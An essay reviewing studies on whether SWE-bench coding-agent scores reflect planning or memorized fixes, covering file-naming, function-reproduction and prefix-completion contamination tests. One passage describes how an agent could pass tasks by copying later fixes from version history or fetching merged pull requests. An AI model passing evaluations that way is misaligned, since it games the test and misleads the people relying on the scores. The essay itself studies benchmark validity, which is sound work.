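# Do SWE-bench scores show that coding agents plan, or that they remember?

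## What does a SWE-bench score measure, and why is it taken as evidence of planning?

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that repair software. Each task is a real bug report or feature request from a public code project, and the system must change the project's code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. The score, called the resolve rate, is the share of tasks on which every test passes. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, drew 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, and the best model in their first trials, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 per cent of them. Scores rose quickly after that. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, reviewed the public leaderboards and found that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of 500 tasks, was 76.8 per cent in September 2025.

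Scores like that have encouraged the belief that coding agents (language models that run commands and edit files in a loop) plan their work much as an engineer would. But the projects, bug reports and fixes are all on the public web, which language models are trained on, so a model may have been trained on the answers before it was tested.

### One task from start to finish

An open-source project keeps its code and its past versions in a repository. A user who finds a bug files an issue. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed change that often includes new tests, and the maintainers merge the change if they accept it. To make a task, Jimenez and colleagues restore the repository to its state before such a pull request and withhold the developer's fix, known as the gold patch.

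The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it was before the fix. The issue averages 195 words. Excluding tests, the repository averages 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, of which the gold patch changes about 33.

Finding the right place to edit, which the field calls localization, therefore seems to be most of the job, but the first experiments only partly support this. A keyword search picked files to show the model, which then wrote its patch in one go, with no agent involved. With room for 27,000 tokens (word fragments) of code, the search missed every file in the gold patch on almost half the tasks. Yet when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 the right files, its resolve rate rose only to 4.8 per cent.

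Later systems work step by step. The AI company Anthropic published a walk-through of one run by its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. The scaffold, the program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results, consisted of a prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model looked over the repository's structure, then wrote and ran a short script that reproduced the bug. It edited the source code, reran the script to check whether the bug was gone, and submitted after 12 steps. Other runs took more than 100 turns. The prompt suggested an approach, but the model was free to choose each step.

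A scaffold can be very small, but the choice of scaffold can make a large difference to the score. In July 2025 the SWE-bench maintainers reported on their website that mini-SWE-agent, which is 100 lines of Python, had reached 65 per cent on Verified. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, cites GPT-4o at 23 per cent with one scaffold and 33.2 per cent with another. A resolve rate therefore measures a model and a scaffold together, and any planning behind it has to be credited to both.

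After the agent finishes, the grader runs two groups of tests on the final code. The fail-to-pass tests come from the developer's pull request. They fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. The regression tests passed before the fix and must still pass after it, so an agent can't repair one function by breaking another. If any test in either group fails, the attempt fails. The grader tests only the final code, so the score doesn't depend on whether the agent searched patiently for the fix or wrote it straight out.

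### Where the tasks come from

Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each fix. They reached the final 2,294 tasks by removing every candidate that would not install, every one in which no test went from failing to passing, and every one whose tests called a function that only the fix introduced, since no one could guess its name.

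Many unfair tasks remained in the benchmark. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting. The hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning in the exact wording the developers chose, in a discussion the agent never sees. An agent that passes this test was either extremely lucky or had seen the fix before.

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to remove such cases. The company hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each task. They graded from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue text was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or higher on either scale. Reviewers flagged 38.3 per cent of tasks for vague issue text and 61.1 per cent for unfair tests. Altogether, OpenAI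 removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest, including as many of the longest tasks as it could. GPT-4o's best score was 16 per cent on the original benchmark and 33.2 per cent on the new set.

This screening did not check whether models had seen the tasks in training. The reviewers judged whether a task was clear and fair, and a task can be both and still be in every model's training data. OpenAI acknowledged this in the announcement, calling contamination likely. In February 2026 it stopped reporting Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and to models recalling fixes from training.

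The tasks are also small, so most of them do not need a long plan. According to Brand and Denain's breakdown of the reviewers' estimates, an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39 per cent of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52 per cent. Only three of the 500 tasks would take more than four hours. The gold patches in the quickest group change five lines on average.

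### From a score to a claim about planning

To judge whether an agent plans, we need a definition of planning. Carlsmith (2021) gives a suitable one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on whether advanced AI systems might seek power against human wishes. His argument applies only to systems with three properties, one of which is agentic planning. A system has this property if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", and does so "on the basis of models of the world".

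Carlsmith counts a system as planning if it uses a model of how its actions lead to outcomes and selects actions whose outcomes rate well by its objectives. The system can use any algorithm, as long as it fits this description closely enough for an observer to predict its behaviour by assuming the description is true. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose its moves, qualifies. A thermostat does not, and neither does a system that only writes out a plan, such as a language model asked for a business plan, unless it uses the plan to select its own actions. He also allows that it may be hard to tell from the outside whether a system is planning.

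Coding agents look like a good place to find planning in language models because they act, see the result and act again towards a stated goal. Carlsmith said that the outputs of an earlier language model, GPT-3, "need not tell us directly" whether anything like planning was involved in producing them. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of its tests for "Model Autonomy", a risk category in its framework for tracking dangerous capabilities. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes recent research on coding agents as emphasising planning, tool use and execution monitoring.

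The inference from a score to planning usually goes unstated. Written out, it runs like this:

1. The agent resolved the issue.
2. Resolving the issue requires localizing a fault in an unfamiliar codebase and putting several steps in order.
3. An agent can do that only by modelling the codebase and choosing its steps on the strength of the model.
4. So the agent models the codebase and plans.

Each premise can fail in a different way. Premise 1 fails if the tests are lax enough to pass a wrong patch. Premise 3 fails if a repair pipeline whose steps a programmer fixed in advance can do the same work. Premise 2 fails if the model remembers the fix from training, because it can then write the fix down without localization or any ordering of steps. A remembered fix counts toward the resolve rate just as much as one the model worked out.

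The conclusion could still be true, since an agent might remember some fixes and plan its way to others, or do both on one task. But a pass that memory could have produced is poor evidence of planning. Writing out a remembered fix is closer to a reflex. Carlsmith illustrates the difference by contrasting planning a trip with pulling a hand off a hot stove, though he warns that the line between the two blurs quickly.

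### Four kinds of exposure, on one invented bug

"The model had seen it" can mean several things, and each weakens premise 2 to a different degree. To distinguish them, suppose that a small Python library called `tickler` sends reminders, and a user files an issue reporting that a monthly reminder set for 31 January next fires on 3 March. The bug is in `month_math.py`, not in the reminder code. A function there called `roll_forward` adds a month and carries any surplus days into the following month. The two-line gold patch caps the day at the last day of the month.

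An agent with no prior knowledge of the bug has to reproduce it, follow the calls from the reminder code to `roll_forward`, notice the spill, write the cap and check that yearly reminders still work.

In **answer recall**, the model was trained on the pull request and has memorized it. It reads the issue and writes the cap into `roll_forward`. It may still run a script before and after the edit because the prompt suggests one, which makes the record of its actions look careful. Recall can also be partial. If the model has memorized only that the fix for this issue went into `month_math.py`, it can still skip localization.

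In the case of repository familiarity, the model's training data includes the rest of `tickler`, its documentation and the questions people ask about it, but not the fix. The model quickly finds `month_math.py`, where the project keeps its date arithmetic, but must then work out which function is wrong and why. This is probably the normal condition on SWE-bench Verified, because nearly half the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, and over 80 per cent come from the five largest projects (Brand and Denain).

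The issue text sometimes contains the solution. For example, if the user ends the report with "I think `roll_forward` should use `min(day, last_day)`", the agent can copy that fix. It can do this without having seen the task in training, so a task written yesterday can have the same defect.

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early count of such cases. The team examined by hand the patches of SWE-agent with GPT-4, then at the top of the leaderboard. Logs confirmed that 251 patches had passed every test, and three of the researchers independently compared each one with the developer's own patch. In 82 cases, or 32.67 per cent, the issue or the comments beneath it gave the solution. One report, from the algebra library sympy, contained the exact code of the fix. Another 78 patches were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and passed only because the tests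 were weak. The team accepted the remaining 91 as genuine fixes, which is 3.97 per cent of the whole benchmark. The abstract gives this as the corrected rate, though a later passage gives 5.49 per cent. Supplied solutions were about as common on Verified, the subset OpenAI screened, where they accounted for 37 of the same agent's 112 passing patches.

The figure of a third is a share of the patches that passed, and it comes from a system that passed few. A weak agent may do best on tasks where someone has told it what to do, so the figure does not carry over to the agents of 2026, which pass most of the tasks. It also counts solutions found in the issue text together with those found in comments. Aleithan and colleagues assumed that models see both, but the SWE-bench dataset keeps hints from comments in a separate field, which Jimenez and colleagues left out of their own experiments. For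 an agent that sees only the issue text, the share must be 32.67 per cent or lower, but the combined count does not show how much lower, if at all.

Brand and Denain reject the complaint itself. Good bug reports often suggest a fix, they argue, and many projects ask for one in their issue templates, so an agent that makes use of the suggestion is doing what a maintainer would do. As a defence of the benchmark's realism this seems right. It does nothing for the inference to planning, because an agent that copies a correct suggestion has not shown that it could find the fault, however ordinary the suggestion was. (Not every suggestion is correct, either. In the sympy example that Brand and Denain discuss, the developers merged something slightly different.)

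Aleithan and colleagues also assembled a replacement set of issues that were filed between November 2023 and August 2024 and did not state a solution. The same agent resolved 0.55 per cent of them. These issues differ from the original ones in more than their dates, so the drop cannot be attributed to memory alone.

An agent that doesn't remember the fix and gets no hint from the issue can still retrieve the fix during the test. It might list the repository's version history, find a later change titled "Cap day at month end", and copy it. With an internet connection, it could fetch the merged pull request instead. Testers can prevent this by restricting the agent's environment. In the set-up described on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, they cut off network access and delete all history later than the original issue.

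Three of these routes replace planning, because an agent that gets the two lines from the model's weights, the user's last sentence or the version history doesn't have to trace anything from the reminder code to `roll_forward`. Familiarity with the repository, however, can help an agent plan. Carlsmith's condition requires a model of the world but doesn't specify when the system must acquire it, and MuZero learns its model of the game before using it to plan. Similarly, an engineer with ten years on Django still plans, and probably plans better because she knows where things are. The conclusion therefore doesn't need the word "unfamiliar" in premise 2. Familiarity does cast doubt on a separate claim, that an agent would do as well on a company's private code.

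When the whole fix is five lines, an agent that can already recall the file has little left to plan. Some cases are also hard to classify as either planning or memory. One Django task in OpenAI's 2026 analysis has hidden tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue text never explicitly asks for. According to GPT-5.2's written reasoning, such a parameter was "maybe" introduced around version 4.1 or 4.2, and the repository is a development copy of 4.1, so the model will have to add the parameter itself. OpenAI traces this to the project's published release notes. The deduction is sensible and is the kind of step a planner should take, but it starts from a remembered piece of the answer.

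Recall and familiarity can be hard to tell apart from a model's behavior. In the `tickler` case, a model will open `month_math.py` first whether it has memorized where this fix went or has only learned where the project keeps its date arithmetic.

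## Can models name the buggy file without seeing the repository?

An agent that opens the right file immediately may remember the fix or may only know the project. One way to start telling these apart is to give the model the issue text without the repository. If it still names the exact file that the developers changed, it cannot have found the file by searching, so the name came from the issue text or from training. Comparing results on older and newer issues then gives some idea of whether the model learned the fix itself in training or just the project's layout.

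### Ten models, a project name and an issue

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, June 2025; fourth version December 2025) ran this test on ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model received the repository's name and the issue text, but no code or list of files, and had to explain its reasoning and then give a single file path. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch. For the invented `tickler` bug, `date_math.py` would not count, because the fix was in `month_math.py`.

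The team used six sets of tasks. Three come from the SWE-bench projects: all 500 Verified tasks, 200 other SWE-bench tasks, and 217 newer issues. The fourth has 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. The last two sets are 39 hand-written instructions to restructure Python code, from RefactorBench, and 75 C# tasks from an internal benchmark.

Some issues include a file path or an import statement, which can reveal the buggy file, so Liang and colleagues also scored the models on only the issues that contain neither. The table shows both scores for o3, the OpenAI reasoning model that did best on Verified. The ten-model averages are simple means of the values labeled on the paper's charts. All scores are percentages.

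| Task set | o3, all issues | o3, no path or import | Ten-model average, all issues | Ten-model average, no path or import |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69 | 63 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 59 | 50 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Seven other popular projects | 55 | 47 | 50.4 | 37.4 |
| RefactorBench | 43 | 42 | 34.2 | 32.7 |
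| C# tasks | 30 | 18 | 25.1 | 12.1 |

Without seeing any code, o3 could name a correct file for three-quarters of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, and for 70 per cent of the issues that did not quote a path. These models have at least learned a lot about where things are in the SWE-bench projects.

### Memory of old issues, or a bias towards twelve projects?

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized particular SWE-bench tasks, since scores fall from Verified to the rest of SWE-bench and fall again on newer issues. They also conclude that models are biased towards the twelve SWE-bench repositories, since models score lower on other equally popular projects. The charts support the claim about memorized tasks much better than the claim about bias.

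A model with special knowledge of the twelve repositories should do better on newer issues from those repositories than on issues from NumPy or pandas. On average, the ten models do no better, scoring 50.0 per cent on the newer issues and 50.4 per cent on the other projects. Four models do better on the newer issues, four do better on the other projects, and two score the same on both.

This is hard to see from the paper's text, which gives a range of 50 to 68 per cent for the newer issues and less than 53 per cent for the outside projects. Those figures would put the SWE-bench repositories well ahead. But the labels on the chart run from 43 to 59 per cent for the newer issues and from 46 to 56 per cent for the outside projects. The labels also contradict the text's statement that the task sets fall in the same order for all ten models' scores. The chart is the better guide because it gives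 a number for every model on every set.

The low scores on RefactorBench and C# add little evidence of bias. RefactorBench instructions average 15 tokens, compared with 451 for a Verified issue, so the model has far less information. The C# issues are longer than Verified's, averaging 586 tokens, but C# is a different language with its own conventions for file layout.

Liang and colleagues expected models to know Verified best because it is the set that everyone reports. Models do score higher on it than on the other SWE-bench tasks, but once issues containing file paths are removed, the average lead is under two points and only six of the ten models do better on Verified. All ten models do much worse on newer issues from the same projects. Their scores there are 9 to 19 points lower than on the 200 SWE-bench tasks outside Verified, and 13 to 24 points lower when issues containing paths are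 excluded.

This drop gives a rough estimate of how much the models remember. Suppose a model remembers the location of the fix for a share *m* of the old tasks, and does as well on the rest as it does on newer issues. If its score on newer issues is *g*, its score on the old tasks will be *m* + (1 − *m*) × *g*. With the averages for issues without paths, 0.568 = *m* + (1 − *m*) × 0.39, so *m* is about 0.29. The same calculation gives 0.32 for Verified. On these assumptions, the models remember the location of the fix for about three in ten old tasks.

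Both assumptions could be wrong. Three in ten is too high if the buggy file is harder to name in newer issues for some reason unrelated to memory, and too low if the models also saw some of those issues in training. The second is quite possible, because Liang and colleagues chose issues that mostly postdate the collection of SWE-bench, and a model released in 2025 may have training data from well after that.

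### Other routes to the right file

A good maintainer could also do well on this test just by knowing the repository. Liang and colleagues did not test any maintainers, so we have no human baseline for judging whether a model's score is suspiciously high.

The comparison with a maintainer doesn't obviously explain the drop on newer issues, though, since a maintainer should locate this year's bugs about as well as those from 2019. But a maintainer keeps up with the project, while a model's knowledge stops when its training data ends. If many of the newer issues concern recently written code, a model would do worse on them even if it had never memorized any fixes. The paper does not report how old the files in each set are.

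The wording of an issue can also point to a file without naming it. The filter removes paths and imports but leaves the names of classes and functions, and many projects name files after what they contain. Liang and colleagues print one scikit-learn issue in which a user complains that `RidgeClassifierCV` rejects the setting `store_cv_values`. That issue includes an import, so the filter should remove it, but even without the import, anyone who knew the library would look for the ridge regression code among its linear models.

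SWE-bench issues contain an unusually large number of such clues. *Multi-CoLoR* (2026), a study of localization in industrial code, found that about 40 per cent of one company's issues contained no code terms, compared with 12.9 per cent of SWE-bench issues. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found that several SWE-bench Verified issues describe the gold patch verbatim, including the files to change.

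Clues like these raise the scores, but they can explain the drop on newer issues only if the old issues contain more of them. The only clue measured, path information, suggests they don't. It appears in 27 per cent of Verified issues, 21 per cent of the other SWE-bench tasks, 26 per cent of the newer issues and 26 per cent of those from outside projects. Class and function names might follow a different pattern, but the paper gives no counts for them.

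Screening is a weaker explanation. It might account for the models' slightly higher scores on Verified than on the rest of SWE-bench, but not for the larger gap between SWE-bench and newer issues. OpenAI removed vague issues when it made Verified, which should make the buggy files easier to name. The 200 SWE-bench tasks outside Verified didn't benefit from this screening, but the models did almost as well on them. When no path was given, the models scored nearly 18 points higher on those 200 tasks than on the newer issues.

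Differences in issue length and project mix are harder to rule out. The paper gives average issue lengths for Verified, RefactorBench and C#, but not for the newer issues or the outside projects, the two sets that matter most to the argument. It doesn't give the project mix of the newer issues either. Nearly half of Verified is Django. If Django's files are easy to name and the newer set has less Django, the average score would fall even if memory played no part. Separate scores for each project would settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

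### Two Claude models, with and without a list of files

Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in December 2025 (*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*). The models had to list the files most likely to need changing, first from the issue text alone and then with the path of every file in the repository added. They never saw any file's contents.

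The team compared Verified with two other sources. From BeetleBox, a large collection of bugs from many projects, they took 500 issues in five Python repositories (Ansible, Airflow, PostHog, LocalStack and LangChain). One of the researchers read the issues and replaced any that were too vague for a developer to act on. From SWE-rebench, a regularly refreshed benchmark in the style of SWE-bench, they used its 109 tasks from January 2025 and 50 from September 2025. Both sets of SWE-rebench tasks are later than November 2024, the knowledge cut-off that the paper gives for the Claude generation it tested.

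According to the abstract, the models did three times better on Verified and were six times better at finding the edited files with no context about the project. These factors depend on strict scoring, which requires the model to name every file in the gold patch. Given only the issue, Claude 3.5 did this for 65 per cent of Verified issues and 12.2 per cent of BeetleBox issues, and Claude 3.7 for 63.2 and 12 per cent, so both did about 5.3 times better on Verified. Compared with the January SWE-rebench tasks, Claude 3.5 did 3.7 times better on Verified and Claude 3.7 did 3.3 times better. Compared with the September tasks, the factors are 5.4 and 7.9.

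The gap is much smaller if the model has to name only one of the files, as in Liang and colleagues' test. Claude 3.5 did so on 72.8 per cent of Verified, 43 per cent of BeetleBox, 35 per cent of the January tasks and 34 per cent of the September tasks. Across both models, the score on Verified was 1.6 to 2.4 times the scores on the other sets.

The strict factors are so large partly because the control tasks involve more files, which makes naming every file much harder. The paper doesn't report how many files each fix touches, but we can calculate a minimum from its results. A model can find some but not all of the files only if there are at least two. Given the list of paths, Claude 3.5 found at least one correct file for 68.6 per cent of BeetleBox issues and every file for 21 per cent, so at least 47.6 per cent of those fixes must touch more than one file. The same subtraction gives at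 least 44 per cent for the January SWE-rebench tasks and 46 per cent for the September ones. On Verified the share is only 14.2 per cent, according to *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, 2026).

The looser measure does not have this problem. If anything, it favours the control tasks, since a fix that touches three files gives the model three chances to be right. So a real gap of around 30 points remains, but the headline factor of six should be dropped.

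Giving Claude 3.5 the list of paths raised its rate of naming at least one correct file from 35 to 87 per cent on the January SWE-rebench tasks, and from 73 to 84 per cent on Verified. With the list, it did as well on the January tasks as on Verified, and Claude 3.7's rates on the two sets were also nearly identical, at 82 per cent each. The January issues therefore can't have been much vaguer than Verified's. Without the list, the models lacked information about which files existed for the January tasks, but they mostly had that information already for Verified.

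Prathifkumar and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the models saw the benchmark tasks in training. They say the task should be "logically impossible to solve" with so little context, but the example of the maintainer shows that this is too strong. They also argue that familiarity with open-source code should carry over to other popular projects. That argument has some force when applied to the BeetleBox results, because Ansible and Airflow are well known. But models don't know all popular projects equally well, and the controls don't match Verified on repository, issue length or number of files. The experiment also lacks newer issues from SWE-bench's own projects, which gave Liang and colleagues their most informative comparison. Its results are equally consistent with models recalling the answers and with models being familiar with the repositories.

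### The same test on models of 2026

The Claude and OpenAI models in these two papers are now old. No one seems to have repeated Liang and colleagues' full comparison on a current model, but several studies from 2026 include something close to it.

*GraphScent* (Naagarajan, 2026) tested whether three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 could name the buggy file within five guesses, given only the repository name and the issue text. One set of 129 issues came from four well-known projects (FastAPI, Rich, Requests and HTTPX). The other had 102 issues from 84 less-studied projects, all dated between January 2025 and May 2026. The largest model succeeded on 43.4 per cent of the first set and 38.2 per cent of the second. But 10 issues in the first set and 39 in the second included the file's name. Without those issues, the scores were 38.7 and 11.1 per cent.

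This shows why the filter matters. It also shows that models can name files in famous projects generally, since only one of the four, Requests, is also a source of SWE-bench tasks. The reason remains unclear because the two sets differ in both fame and date, and Naagarajan does not claim that Gemma had never seen the newer issues. Model size also made a large difference. When issues from well-known projects didn't give the file name away, the smallest model named a correct file for only 8.4 per cent of them.

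Fattha and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of a repository's fame from that of an issue's date. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to list the files to change for 105 issues from Ansible, the library catalogue Open Library and the web browser qutebrowser. They scored the lists by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses files or names wrong ones. Without access to the repository, Sonnet scored 0.465 on Ansible issues from 2020 and 0.497 on 19 Ansible issues from 2026, 16 of which postdate its training data. It scored 0.223 on Open Library.

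A recent model can evidently name the buggy file for many issues whose fixes it has never seen, at least in a project as widely used as Ansible. If it relied mostly on memory of old fixes, its 2026 score should be much lower than its 2020 score, and it isn't. But Fattha and colleagues rightly warn against reading much into the comparison between years. The 2026 fixes touch fewer files. An AI agent with access to the fixes also wrote the 2025 and 2026 issue texts, although none of those texts names a changed file. They conclude that the strong Ansible results suggest familiarity with a popular project, but that they can't use their data to distinguish this from memorized fixes.

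Without repository access, 36 per cent of the paths that Haiku listed and 20 per cent of those that Sonnet listed were for source files that did not exist in that version of the project. On Open Library, the models often left out the top-level folder. They seem to have known part of the layout and guessed the rest.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested recall on Verified itself. Human experts showed a model each issue one piece at a time and checked whether its answers contained details the prompt had not yet given, such as the affected files. They found clear evidence of leakage on more than 65 per cent of the tasks for every model tested, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A correct file name counts as evidence, so part of that figure could again come from familiarity with the project.

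A stricter test would remove the issue text as well. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 120 bugs in distributed systems, includes a trial in which the model receives only the project's name and the issue number, so it could name a correct file only from memory or by luck. The model named no correct files. Adding the number to the full bug report didn't help it find the right functions either. Its coverage was 17.1 per cent with the number and 21.1 per cent without. These results suggest that the model wasn't relying on memory of the benchmark's bugs, but they aren't conclusive, because a model might remember a bug from its description and not from its number.

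### What a named file leaves open about the resolve rate

A correct file name shows that the model has useful knowledge before it starts work. For the old SWE-bench tasks, some of that knowledge is probably specific to the task, since scores consistently fall on newer issues from the same projects. But no one can tell from the file name alone whether the model used such knowledge on any single task. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about whole patches: a model may produce something close to the developers' fix because it memorized the fix or because it inferred it from the issue.

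The model might still have succeeded without this knowledge, because an agent in an ordinary SWE-bench run can search the whole repository. In experiments by Fattha and colleagues, Haiku's F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.677 once it could explore the code over many turns. Remembering the file may only reduce the number of steps an agent takes, without changing the resolve rate.

Nor does the right file guarantee a fix, as Claude 2's early results showed. Later systems are far better at writing the fix, but finding files still seems to be a poor predictor of success. *Scrouting* (2026) measured how well a small model located the relevant files for 266 tasks from Ansible, Open Library and qutebrowser. It found 57.5 per cent of the files on tasks that the full system went on to solve and 55.2 per cent on tasks that the system failed. (The scouting model's misses may matter less than they seem to, if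 the coding agent can look for itself.)

These results weaken the argument about planning more directly. If a model can name the buggy file from the issue text, a pass isn't evidence that the agent traced the bug between files, even if it did search carefully. o3 could name the file for 76 per cent of tasks in Verified, where about 86 per cent of fixes touch a single file. When a fix touches only one file, a single remembered or correctly guessed path completes the search for files. The agent still has to find the faulty lines and write a change that passes the tests, and the file-path test measures neither.

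## Can models reproduce the fix itself?

A model can often guess the name of a buggy file from the issue text. It is much less likely to guess the exact wording of a fix, so a line-for-line match with the developers' code is better evidence that the model remembers the fix. But a model that has never seen the fix could also produce a match, either because it remembers the old function or because the bug is small and has only one natural repair.

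### Rewriting a deleted function

Liang and colleagues followed their file-name test with two tests on code. In one, function reproduction, they took each file the developers had changed and deleted every function the gold patch altered. The model received the rest of the file, the issue text and the names of the missing functions, and had to write those functions in full. It could not open other files or run any code.

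They scored the result by five-token overlap, which is the share of runs of five consecutive tokens in the model's code that also occur in the developers' fixed version. Suppose the fix for the `tickler` bug is `day = min(day, last_day)`. If each name and symbol counts as one token, the line has eight tokens and therefore four runs of five. A model that writes `day = min(day, month_end)` scores 50 per cent, because only the two runs that stop before the last name match. A model that writes `if day > last_day: day = last_day` scores zero, although its code also fixes the bug.

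Of the eight models tested, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap on every task set. The averages below are simple means of the percentages on the paper's chart.

| Task set | Claude 4 Opus | Eight-model average |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.9 | 16.8 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 28.7 | 14.8 |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 18.2 | 9.9 |
| Seven other popular projects | 13.9 | 8.1 |
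| RefactorBench | 18.1 | 10.6 |
| C# tasks | 16.4 | 12.7 |

The results are roughly what we would expect if models remembered old fixes. All eight models reproduced less of the code for newer issues than for the SWE-bench tasks outside Verified, although both sets come from the same projects. Liang and colleagues also suggest that models have memorized Verified's solutions in particular, because human evaluators judged those solutions to be of high quality. This seems wrong, since OpenAI's reviewers graded the issue texts and the tests, not the fixes, and the average overlap on Verified is only two points higher than on other SWE-bench tasks.

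Function reproduction also gives some evidence that models are familiar with the repositories. Seven of the eight models reproduced more on newer issues than on outside projects, though the average difference is under two points.

The 34.9 per cent means little without these comparisons, because code is repetitive and some overlap occurs by chance. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, gave nine open models real code and checked whether the next five tokens matched. This is easier than rewriting a function, since the model starts from genuine code. On repositories from 2024, which the models had probably not seen, the matches averaged 47 per cent for Java and 48 per cent for Python. One older model, CodeGen-Multi, matched 65 per cent on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench and 42 per cent on new Python code. Seven of the other eight matched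 slightly less often on the SWE-bench subset than on the new code. They also found that larger models reproduce more, and the largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters.

A function also contains much more than its fix. The gold patch may change two lines of a function that has been in the repository for years, so a model that remembers the old function will score well even if it has never seen the new lines. Liang and colleagues therefore also compared each output with the buggy version. On Verified, Claude 4 Opus's code overlapped 6.2 percentage points more with the fixed function than with the buggy one. Its overlap with the buggy function must have been about 29 per cent, so most of the 34.9 per cent comes from code that the developers didn't change.

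On newer issues, six of the eight models wrote code that was closer to the buggy version. This change of direction is better evidence of remembered fixes than the headline figure, though it amounts to only a few points. If the newer issues are harder, the same change could appear without any memory of the old fixes, because a model that fails to repair a bug will also write something close to the buggy version.

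### Continuing from the line before the fix

Prefix completion gives the model the code just before each block the gold patch changes, without the issue text, and asks it to continue. Liang and colleagues compared each continuation with the developers' code, over as many lines as the patch changes there, and counted a task as compromised if at least one block matched exactly.

The share of Verified tasks with a match ranged from 11.7 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini to 31.6 per cent for Claude 4 Opus. It was about 12 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, 21.4 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet, and between 17 and 19 per cent for GPT-4.1 and two versions of GPT-4o.

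Short fixes can be easy to guess, which weakens this test. It otherwise seems the more direct one, since a model with no information about a bug has no reason to repair it. In `roll_forward`, for example, if the code above the gap has just computed `last_day`, a model could guess `day = min(day, last_day)` without having seen it. Real fixes can be just as small, such as one in the astronomy library astropy that only replaces the value `1` with `right` at the end of a line. A patch with several blocks also gives the model several chances to match one of them.

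Results on newer issues would show how often models match the fix by guessing, but Liang and colleagues ran this test only on Verified. The rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus could mean that later models memorized more, or that they are better at predicting what a programmer would write.

The two code tests also rank the models differently. Both versions of GPT-4o scored about 18 per cent on prefix completion, compared with about 12 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 13 or 14 per cent on function reproduction, where Claude scored 18.5. At least one of the tests must depend on something besides how many fixes a model has memorized.

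### Questioning the models directly

In its February 2026 analysis, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. GPT-5 could see the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details that its own questions had not supplied. It could change its instructions, try a new tactic or write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model graded the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

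One of these is the task django-11451, about a login function called `authenticate`. The function searched the database for a user even when it had no username. GPT-5.2 received the task's identifier and most of the issue's title, and had to guess the code change. It named the right file and function and produced both lines of the fix:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
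```

GPT-5.2 put the lines in the wrong place, though OpenAI describes its answer as the exact gold patch. Some Django sites identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address, and `authenticate` has a step that looks for it. The developers' check comes after that step, but GPT-5.2's comes before it, so a call that supplied only an email address and a password would fail.

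The title given to GPT-5.2 already specified that the function should make no query when the username is missing, and an early return is the obvious way to do that. Including the password in the check is harder to guess, so it is better evidence of memory.

An agent on an ordinary run could write the fix without remembering it or guessing, because the issue text mentions the password and shows where the fix goes. In *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, Augustin pasted the existing function into his report. Just after the step that looks for the username, he added a comment that the username and password can both be missing at this point.

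The evidence of exposure is stronger for django-11099. Django's rule for valid usernames ended in `$`, which in Python also allows a line break at the end of the name, and the fix replaced `$` with `\Z` in two places. Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave the right file, both changed lines and their line numbers from the task's identifier alone, which does not contain enough information to work them out.

Here too, though, the bug report contains most of the answer. In *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, Grosse proposed a rule that differs from the developers' only in its opening characters. Gemini's version of the report has the developers' rule instead of his, so it had evidently memorized the patch better than the issue, perhaps because the patched line appears in every later copy of the file.

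The Claude example is weaker evidence. When GPT-5 asked about a task from astropy, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code that the fix removed. Those lines were in the library before the fix, so a model trained only on an older release could have quoted them. GPT-5's question had also mentioned that the change stopped an automatic conversion, which the deleted lines performed.

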